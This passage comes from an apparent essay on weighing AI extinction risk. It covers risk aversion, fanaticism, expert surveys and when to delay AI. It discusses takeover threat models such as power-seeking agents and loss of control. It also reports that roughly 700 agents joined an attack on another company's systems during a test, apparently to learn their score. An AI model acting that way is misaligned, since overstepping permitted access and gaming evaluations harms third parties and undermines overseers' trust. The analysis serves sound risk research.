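Catastrophe aversion can also increase each person's risk of dying. With the squared measure, the planner would rather let 2.5 billion people die for certain than accept a 10 percent chance of extinction. This choice would raise everyone's chance of dying from 10 to about 32 percent, so if people cared only about their own survival, they would all vote against it.

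Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this conflict to the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's 1980 work. Its example is a region that expects an earthquake and must divide protection among its buildings. Suppose the region has three buildings, with one person in each, and enough protection to make two completely safe. Dividing the protection equally gives each person a two-thirds chance of survival. One person dies on average either way, but with equal protection, how much the number of deaths can vary depends on how the collapses are linked.

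| Protection | How the collapses are linked | No deaths | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings only | No chance involved | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal | Independent | 30% | 44% | 22% | 4% |
| Equal | Exactly one collapses, at random | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal | All collapse or none do | 67% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Keeney proved that when individual risks are independent, making them more equal always widens the spread of total deaths. Later work found that the conflict can disappear when the risks are linked, as in the third row. Blanchet and colleagues showed that if the planner doesn't know how the risks are linked, protecting people more equally always increases uncertainty about the total.

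Like the last row, an AI that kills either everyone or nobody gives people equal chances of dying and the widest possible spread in the number of deaths. If a tenth of humanity died at random, people would also have equal chances, but the number of deaths would be fixed. A planner who wants equal chances and dislikes catastrophes should therefore prefer this to the gamble.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey's approach leads to the opposite preference. The planner first judges how good each final outcome is, including how unequal it is, and then averages over the probabilities. Suppose everyone has 40 years left, and the planner scores an outcome by averaging the square roots of people's remaining years and squaring the result. If a tenth of people die, the score is 32.4 instead of the plain average of 36, because the loss falls entirely on the victims. A 10 percent chance of extinction scores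 0.9 × 40, or 36. This planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 19 percent to avoid the certain death of a tenth. The planner still ranks the survivors' world far above extinction, which scores zero, but would risk everyone's life to avoid unequal outcomes, and few people value equality that much.

### Killing 97 percent so that the rest live longer

A critic used this equivalence to argue against Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing. In Bostrom's simplest model, an extinction risk of up to 97 percent is worth taking if survivors would live 1,400 years, and he notes in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model therefore also implies that it would be worth killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years per person, compared with 40 if nobody did anything.

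Most people would find this monstrous. The critic adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble even worse, because 3 percent of humanity is 240 million people, who could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises up to that level of risk, not that the risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether extra years lose value, though his later models add some of what is missing. He also gave two reasons to treat the cases differently. Actively killing people may be worse than letting technological progress continue, even if the results are the same. And a lottery that gives everyone equal chances still produces extremely unequal outcomes, which Fleurbaey's planner dislikes.

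The point about inequality is sound, but it doesn't help someone who also cares about descendants. The distinction between killing and letting progress continue might excuse a government that fails to stop AI, but it is a weaker excuse for a company that switches on a system it believes could kill everyone. The more elaborate models arrive at lower figures, but as the critic pointed out, they still treat a chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people.

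### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative to expected utility for people who care about how good the worst outcome is. In risk-weighted expected utility, the planner ranks the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The planner starts with the worst and adds each improvement, multiplied by a weight:

u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

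P₂ is the probability of getting at least the second-worst outcome, P₃ of getting at least the third-worst, and so on. The function r turns each probability into a weight. If r(P) = P, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², the planner is risk-averse, because an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of only one quarter.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives a case in which most people would allow choosing the option with lower expected value. Someone can have 30 extra units of a good for certain, or a 50 percent chance of 100. Each unit is worth as much as the last, so diminishing marginal utility plays no part. The gamble has an expected value of 50, yet it seems reasonable to take the 30. If the probability of winning is squared to give its weight, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 100, or 25,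 which is less than the sure 30.

Squared weights lower the break-even risk from 33 to 18 percent in the choice between a safe 100 and an AI worth 150 if it succeeds. They also make a 10 percent chance of extinction as bad as losing 19 percent of people for certain. So far, risk aversion only makes the planner more careful about extinction.

### How risk aversion could favour extinction

Pettigrew argues that it can do the reverse, because extinction may not be the worst outcome. He supposes that humanity has four possible futures, one of which is extinction, and that donating to a charity lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The probabilities of the other three futures then rise in proportion to how likely each already was. He measures value in years of life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

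| Future | Value | Probability now | Change from the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | up 1 in 10 billion |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | 99% | up 1 in 100,000 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | down 1 in 100,000 |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | up 1 in a trillion |

The donation raises expected value by about a billion years of happy life. The numbers are invented, and they are optimistic because they make a long happy future a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one.

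With squared weights, however, the same donation does as much harm as losing 18 million years of happy life. The weight on the best future falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, while the weight on avoiding the worst one roughly doubles. A donation that made extinction slightly more likely would therefore count as an improvement. Even a planner who isn't very risk-averse would reach this result. If r(P) is P raised to some power, any power above about 1.4 is enough, and preferring the sure 30 units to the gamble for 100 implies a power of at least 1.74.

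The argument depends on the premise that preventing extinction makes a long miserable future more likely. If such a future were impossible, extinction would be the worst outcome, and the donation would only move probability from it to better ones, so no degree of risk aversion could count against donating. The same conclusion would follow if the charity spent enough on preventing tyranny to cancel the one-in-a-trillion increase in the chance of a miserable future.

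Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) make a similar reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. They argue that a given cut in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction peacefully. A voluntary end to humanity would need everyone to stop having children, while a war or a climate disaster might leave survivors in misery. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He expects many readers to reject one of the argument's ethical premises instead, but remains agnostic himself.

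Risk aversion therefore supports caution about AI if the worst outcome AI could bring is extinction, and supports it more strongly if AI could also bring lasting misery. It supports going ahead only if declining AI leaves a greater chance of something worse than extinction.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Nearly all of the billion years that Pettigrew's donation adds come from raising the chance of the best future by one in ten billion. He calculates that if the same money could save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add about 7,000 years of life. By expected welfare, the tiny increase in that chance is worth more than 100,000 times as much as saving the children.

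In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that for any sure benefit, a tiny chance of some vast enough benefit is better. This view can favour taking a risk of extinction as well as avoiding one. Jones's planner with log utility, for example, is fanatical in accepting any risk short of certain death for infinite consumption.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that avoiding fanaticism leads to other trouble. Suppose someone has ten more years of good life for certain. They can swap this for a prize ten times as large, if they let the probability of getting it fall by 1 percent of its current value. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 2,000 of them, they have about two chances in a billion of living for 10²⁰⁰¹ years and will almost certainly die at once. There are three ways to respond:

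- Accept the final gamble, which is reckless.
- Refuse one of the swaps, which is timid. At some point even a prize ten times as large, or larger, wouldn't justify a slightly lower chance of getting it.
- Accept every swap but deny that the end is better than the start. Someone who thinks this way might pay for each swap and then pay again to get back to where they began.

A planner can be timid by putting an upper limit on value. Suppose n trillion good lives are worth n/(n + 1), which never exceeds 1, and the choice is between 100 billion lives for certain and a 5 percent chance of 100 trillion. If nobody else ever lives, the sure option is worth 0.091 and the gamble 0.050. But if 10 trillion people lived good lives in a lost civilisation, the sure option adds only 0.0008 and the gamble adds 0.0041. This planner should then gamble, although the choice doesn't affect those people. Hayden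 Wilkinson, a philosopher who defends fanaticism, uses this kind of dependence to argue against the alternatives to it.

Ignoring very small probabilities creates different problems. A rule that treats every risk below two in a million as zero would allow a company to run an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. It would also allow the company to run 100,000 such experiments, for a total risk of nearly 10 percent. A planner could add up the risks before applying the threshold, but then the answer would depend on which acts the planner groups together.

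These puzzles matter little to a government that thinks AI carries a 5 percent risk of extinction. No sensible threshold for ignoring small risks would exclude 5 percent, and the government can compare it with a break-even risk without relying on a vast future. They matter much more to a donor whose gift reduces the risk by one in a million. That reduction saves 320,000 expected years of life if we count only people alive now, but the donor will almost certainly make no difference, and nobody can measure such a small effect.

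The possible size of the future can still lead to fanaticism, if the planner refuses a 5 percent risk of extinction only because there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the future population would be enormous.

### When nobody knows the probability

According to *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty*, economists have usually assumed that a planner knows enough to find the best action. With AI, the planner may know only that the extinction risk lies within a range, a situation economists call ambiguity. Suppose experts' estimates range from 1 to 40 percent, and the choice is again between 100 and 150.

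An ambiguity-averse planner might judge each option by its expected welfare under the worst probability in the range. AI is then worth 0.6 × 150, or 90, and the planner declines it. A less cautious planner might take a weighted average of this worst figure and the best figure, 148.5, and go ahead unless the worst figure gets more than 83 percent of the weight.

The cautious verdict holds only if the path without AI is safe enough. If pandemics and wars might also cause extinction on that path, with a probability of up to 5 percent, the worst case for declining AI is 95 and the planner still declines. If the upper figure is 15 percent, the worst case is 85 and the planner chooses AI. These comparisons assume that the range for AI already covers all dangers on the AI path. The decision now depends on the highest plausible estimate of the risk from pandemics and wars, which nobody knows either.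 Ignoring probabilities and comparing only the worst outcomes is no better, because both paths can end in extinction and therefore tie.

Combining the experts' beliefs is a separate difficulty. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) propose that a planner should follow people's shared preferences when those preferences hold despite imprecise beliefs. This rule gives no guidance in this example, because AI is better than the safer path if the extinction risk is 1 percent but worse if it is 40 percent.

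*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) opens with experts who disagree about whether AI will bring medical progress or human extinction. Mudekereza studies a planner who adds up people's welfare but worries that all their beliefs may be wrong. He proves that, under his conditions, this planner adopts a single person's belief rather than a compromise, and so behaves like a dictator. The planner regards a blend of two theories as a statistical artefact with less evidence behind it than either theory has. For example, if one expert puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and another at 40 percent, neither believes the average of 20.5 percent.

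In the example, the average would make AI worth about 119, so the planner would go ahead, but adopting the pessimist's belief would reverse the decision. Combining beliefs becomes possible if people have different tastes and at least some of them share a belief, which is a demanding condition for experts on AI. The theorem is not evidence that governments should listen to one expert. A later version, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, makes clear that the result holds only under several requirements, and a planner who finds dictatorship unacceptable can drop one of them.

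### Whether a few may gamble for everyone

People disagree about both how large the risk is and how much risk to take. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) suggests that a planner should take the public's attitude to uncertainty as given unless there is a better source. Buchak thinks that anyone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew would combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give the cautious ones extra weight.

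His example is a hiker who leads a roped group in bad weather and can't consult the others. Climbing on would give them a wonderful view above the clouds but could cause serious injury, and a few of them are known to be cautious. Most people think the leader should turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that this is the common intuition but explain it by consent. On their account, the leader should avoid exposing people to a significant risk of harm they haven't agreed to. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. They claim only that such a duty fits ordinary judgements better than giving extra weight to caution does, not that the duty exists.

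They also show that respecting attitudes to risk can conflict with impartiality. Suppose Ann and Bob both use squared weights, and a policy can give them benefits of 1 or 10.

| Policy | Person | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Bob | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Ann | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ann prefers A because it gives her a sure benefit. Bob also prefers A, since he will probably get nothing under either policy and A gives him a chance at the 10. But in every column the two policies produce the same pair of benefits and differ only in who gets which. A planner who cares equally about Ann and Bob therefore has no reason to prefer either policy, even though Ann and Bob both prefer A.

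Future people make this harder, because a decision can change which attitudes to risk exist. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's cases, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who would face a gamble between a very good and a very bad life and would grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who would have a merely satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, she should have had the other one, judged by that child's attitude to risk. *Respect for Others' Risk Attitudes and the Long-Run Future* argues more generally that nobody has found a suitable way to combine people's risk attitudes when the number of people can vary.

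Requiring everyone's consent would rule out any gamble with extinction, because eight billion people will never all agree to one. Applied strictly, the same rule would also forbid cars and power stations, which put strangers at risk every day. One answer is to let people impose a risk if everyone exposed to it can expect to benefit overall.

A gamble can raise average expected welfare while lowering expected welfare for most people. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 100 on the safer path. If AI succeeds, two of them get 330 and the other eight get 105, so the average is 150. With a 20 percent risk of extinction, counted as zero welfare, average expected welfare rises to 120, but for the eight it falls to 84. If the gains were shared equally, all ten would have an expected welfare of 120. The agreement to share would have to be binding before anyone took the gamble, because extinction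 would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

Delay also affects people without their consent, including those who will die of diseases that AI might have cured. Expected welfare counts their deaths like any others. Many moral views treat killing people as worse than failing to save them, and on those views the objection to imposing the gamble is stronger than the objection to waiting. Bostrom used the same distinction in his reply, but here it counts against whoever launches the AI.

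In a related complaint, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to studying existential risk defines the danger by the loss of vast amounts of value, on assumptions that most people don't share, and that this is undemocratic in a field that claims to speak for humanity. If they are right, experts who rely on the total view have no authority over the public, whether they accept the gamble or refuse it. Elected governments have a better claim to decide. But the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's population, so if an American president approved the gamble, most of the people it could kill would have had no vote in choosing that president.

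## How estimates of AI risk enter the comparison

A planner needs a probability of extinction to compare with the break-even risk. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2, the break-even risk is 4.9 percent if AI only speeds up growth and 29 percent if it also halves mortality. Published estimates of AI risk range from about 0.1 percent to 75 percent, so a planner could find one to support almost any decision. The estimates vary partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

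### Where the numbers come from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. It writes to everyone it can find who published at leading AI conferences and journals, pays them to answer, and doesn't mention extinction in the invitation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The researchers asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave each respondent one of three wordings at random. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

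AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, about 10 percent of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general wording, the median estimate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of respondents gave a risk of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

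Few people replied, so the sample may overrepresent those who fear AI. Grace, in *FAQ*, points out that nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the concern about bias, but it also suggests that expertise had little effect on the figure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the question. Grace says people should treat the answers as rough estimates.

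The Forecasting Research Institute compares the estimates of AI experts with those of superforecasters, people who have a strong record on short-term questions. In its 2022 tournament, the experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent and the superforecasters put it below 1 percent, according to Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* In May and June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 2.4 percent among superforecasters, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. An earlier wave of the panel, described in LEAP (2025), had 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

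The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project and is a judgment, not a survey result. Gan describes it as the probability that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during a "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The estimate assumes that companies go through this period at full speed, in 18 months.

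Several people at AI companies also gave personal estimates in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates: about 50 percent, with no period named, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and reportedly 70 percent within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

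| Who | Event | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No period given | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Panel experts, 2026 (median) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026 (median) | The same | By 2100, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
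| Hubinger | Extinction caused by AI | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Williams | Extinction caused by AI | Three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible loss of control | 18 months, at full speed | 75% |

### Making the estimates comparable

Estimates of AI risk depend on which event is being forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The same panel gives only a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to be catastrophic by 2030. But that study counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so its figures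 are of little use for estimating extinction risk.

A planner can roughly convert an estimate of catastrophe risk into one of extinction risk. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. If the same four-to-one ratio holds for the 2026 panel, its 5 percent estimate implies an extinction risk of a little over 1 percent.

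The AI Impacts question needs a different correction, because it also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose power. In the earlier example, success was worth 150 to people now alive, comfortable disempowerment 80 and extinction zero. Compared with success, disempowerment is therefore a loss of 70 and extinction a loss of 150. For people now alive, a 10 percent chance of one or the other is as bad as an extinction risk of between 4.7 and 10 percent, depending on how the 10 percent divides between the two. News reports often blur these outcomes. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, refers to extinction, but the article quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

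To turn a probability p over a period into a yearly hazard, we divide −ln(1 − p) by the number of years in the period.

- One of the wordings in the 2023 survey asked about the next 100 years, and its median was 5 percent. That gives 0.0513/100, or about 0.05 percent a year.
- Hubinger's 10 percent within ten years gives 0.105/10, or about 1 percent a year. If that hazard lasted a century, the total risk would be 65 percent.
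- The AI Futures Project's 75 percent in 18 months gives 1.386/1.5, or 0.92 a year. That is nearly 8 percent a month.

In Jones's first model, a planner who expects 10 percent growth should never switch on an AI whose hazard exceeds about 1.7 percent a year. Hubinger's figure is below that limit, while the AI Futures Project's is 55 times the limit. But converting estimates to annual hazards assumes that the hazard is constant, and the project's figure covers only the takeoff. Someone who thinks the danger lies mainly in the transition should instead use the unconverted 75 percent in Jones's second model, after adjusting for the difference between loss of control and extinction.

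The experts on the 2026 panel seem to see the danger differently, as more like a state risk than a single dangerous step. Their median estimates are 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. These imply a nearly constant hazard of roughly 0.07, 0.09 and 0.06 percent a year in the three periods.

A break-even risk applies if society builds the AI, whereas most forecasts also cover futures in which nobody does. If someone gives a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 50 percent chance that anyone will build an AI able to cause one, then their estimate of the risk from building it is 10 percent.

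A forecast includes whatever safety work the forecaster expects. Some panel members thought smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If a government cited their low estimates as a reason not to write such rules, one reason for those estimates would no longer hold. Williams and the AI Futures Project leave out regulation or a slowdown, which is partly why their estimates are so high.

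### The level of risk and what an act would remove

These corrections give the level of risk, which a planner compares with the break-even figure. To decide whether to delay AI or spend money on safety, the planner also has to know how much that would reduce the risk. A year's delay might lower a 30 percent risk to 20 percent, or only to 29.9 percent.

With the earlier prizes of 150 now and 140 after a delay, if the risk now is 30 percent, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 5 percentage points. If the risk is 10 percent, the cut must be more than about 6.4 points. At 5 percent, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk. The current risk therefore limits how much a delay could gain, but the planner still has to find out how much the delay would actually reduce the risk.

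There is very little evidence on how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. The closest comes from the 2026 panel, whose median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. The scenarios describe how capable AI has become by 2030 (a match for the best humans if progress is rapid, a good assistant if it is slow), and progress might be slow just because the research turned out to be hard. A slowdown forced by a government might therefore reduce the risk by less than 8 percentage points, especially if other countries carried on.

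The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also rated each risk assuming people adopt cost-effective precautions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that, with precautions, five of the 24 risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent, down from 18, and all 24 were above 5 percent. So these experts expect precautions to help without making the danger negligible, though they defined catastrophe much more broadly than extinction.

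Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Modelers therefore have to assume an answer. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the same safety rule cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. The rule removes nearly half of the cumulative hazard in both cases, but it lowers the risk by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. Jones likewise assumes both the extinction risk, 1 percent in his baseline, and the share of it that spending can remove.

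### Averaging experts who disagree

Suppose half of the experts put the extinction risk at 1 percent and half at 30 percent. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 15.5 percent. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that extinction happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds here are 1/99 and 3/7, and the square root of their product is 0.066, which corresponds to a probability of 6.2 percent.

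The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means makes no difference with Jones's two break-even risks. Both means are above 4.9 percent, so the planner declines AI if it brings only growth, and both are below 29 percent, so the planner accepts it if it also halves mortality. But at a break-even risk of 10 percent, which Jones's second model gives for fast growth with γ = 1.5, the planner would decline AI using the arithmetic mean and accept it using the geometric mean.

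Real experts' estimates can be further apart. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 10.1 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 percent. If the whole risk were extinction, whether growth alone justified the gamble would depend on which average was used.

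The arithmetic mean is right if one camp has the correct theory and the planner can't tell which. The risk is then equally likely to be 30 percent or 1 percent, so the chance of dying is 15.5 percent. Averaging the expected welfare that each camp predicts would lead to the same decision.

The geometric mean makes more sense if everyone is judging the same evidence and making their own errors. Suppose the true risk is 2 percent, and one expert overstates the odds tenfold while another understates them tenfold, so that they report about 17 percent and 0.2 percent. The geometric mean of their odds gives the correct 2 percent, whereas the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 8.6 percent. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the optimists in the first example said one in a million instead of 1 percent, it would fall from 6.2 percent to less than 0.1 percent, while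 the arithmetic mean would barely move. This is a serious weakness because few people can tell whether their own view is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

The camps on AI risk seem to disagree more because they hold rival theories than because they make different errors in measuring the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, even though it paid participants for persuading others. Such disagreement favours the arithmetic mean, but the camps need not have equal weight. If the concerned group puts the risk at 20 percent and the other group puts it at 0.12 percent, the weighted average passes 4.9 percent once the planner gives the concerned group about a 24 percent chance of being right.

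A median can be too low for a planner who maximises expected welfare, because it stays the same however worried the most worried half of respondents are. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median is 10 percent and the mean is 18.3 percent. Relying on the single best expert wouldn't remove the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

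Adding more opinions improves an estimate only if they are partly independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 AI models the AI Impacts question, and warns that their answers probably reflect their training data, which includes the published surveys. Estimates from human experts who read each other's work have the same problem to a lesser degree.

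### The arguments behind low and high numbers

To weight the camps, a planner has to judge their arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one of the main arguments for high risk into steps, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out as six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
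3. Agents with the right goals are much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some agents with the wrong goals seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps and got more than 10 percent, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, while reviewers who used the same framework reached other figures. The product depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If each step has a probability of 80 percent given the ones before it, the product is 26 percent. At 60 percent each, the product is 4.7 percent, just below Jones's lower cutoff.

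Thorstad disputes the idea behind the third and fourth steps, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with many different goals might all seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue it whatever the consequences. Most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, because they care about other things too. The argument requires AI agents that would seek power even if it meant permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the usual examples nor the mathematical theorems show this. The examples mostly involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that was trained to open chests but collected keys instead. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

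The distinction is sound, and anyone whose high estimate depends on the usefulness of power alone should lower it. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence, because a model's answer about an imaginary case may not match an agent's behavior when it has a task to finish. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, mainly to find out how the test would score them. Breaking into another company's systems for the sake of a score is still very far from seeking control over humanity. Thorstad also aims only to show that leading arguments fail, so he doesn't offer a low probability in their place. His argument doesn't cover people who use AI to make a pathogen, or a nuclear war that AI helps to escalate, both of which members of the 2026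 panel mentioned.

The highest estimates come from people who think present methods can't produce safe superhuman AI. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case. They argue that AI won't stop improving at the human level, that the goals people specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect a neural network's plans because they grow it instead of designing it. If all of this is true, extinction is likely. But the second claim is close to one that Thorstad says nobody has established, and not understanding a system's goals isn't evidence that they are deadly.

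Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped create modern AI, makes a more modest case in the same article. He says a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade doesn't seem unreasonable, since people have never made anything smarter than themselves, but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Someone equally uncertain could perhaps have said 3 percent or 30 percent.

### The record of such forecasts

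Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its tournament partly to test whether people who forecast accurately over a few years also do so over decades, and it won't have the full answer until after 2050.

The record of AI progress forecasts isn't encouraging. AI Impacts asks when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. The respondents changed between surveys, but if the early answers had been well judged, we would expect later ones to move in both directions. The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement.

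Estimates of the danger have changed much less than estimates of the timing. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which technical AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 7 percent, and people in more speculative fields put it at around 20 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 percent in 2022 and 5 percent in 2026, while its superforecasters stayed at about 2 percent. The experts in 2022 and 2026 weren't the same people. Still, the 2026 panel thinks such a catastrophe is about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so one would expect the estimates to rise after years in which progress was faster than forecasters had predicted.

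Survival won't settle the disagreement quickly either. Suppose a planner thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 30 percent a decade. If humanity survives the next ten years, the probability of the higher figure falls only from 50 to 41 percent, and the average risk for the following decade is still 13 percent. The participants in the adversarial collaboration therefore looked for other events that would change their minds, and chose questions that will have answers by 2030.

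## When waiting for safer AI is worth its cost

A planner can use a break-even risk to decide whether to accept a gamble today. But the odds may be better next year, because researchers can use the time to make AI safer. Meanwhile, people keep dying of other causes, and humanity still faces other dangers. A planner who can wait therefore needs a rule for when to stop waiting.

### Safety gains against background risk

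Damon Binder published a very simple rule of this kind in 2021. His planner cares only about the chance that humanity ends up with a safe superintelligence. Each year something else may wipe out humanity first, at a constant hazard λ, and an AI launched at time t turns out safe with probability p(t). The chance of a good outcome is therefore

e^(−λt) × p(t)

Each extra year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion λ and raises the second, p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as p grows by a larger percentage each year than λ. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

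Suppose AI launched today would have a 20 percent chance of being fatal, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. This exceeds the background hazard of 0.1 percent a year that Stern assumed, so the planner should wait. The gain shrinks each year, and the planner launches after about 29 years, when the risk is just under 1 percent. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the planner launches after eight years, at a risk of about 9 percent.

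The choice of λ depends on whose survival matters. A government that expects a rival to destroy it, and cares as much about that as about human extinction, would use a higher λ and launch AI at a risk too high for everyone else.

### The cost of waiting for people alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only existing people, so the background risk is their ordinary chance of dying. He compares 40 years of life with 1,400 and calculates that the highest acceptable risk is 97 percent. That threshold applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Someone who can wait has no reason to accept a risk close to that high if a few years of research would halve it.

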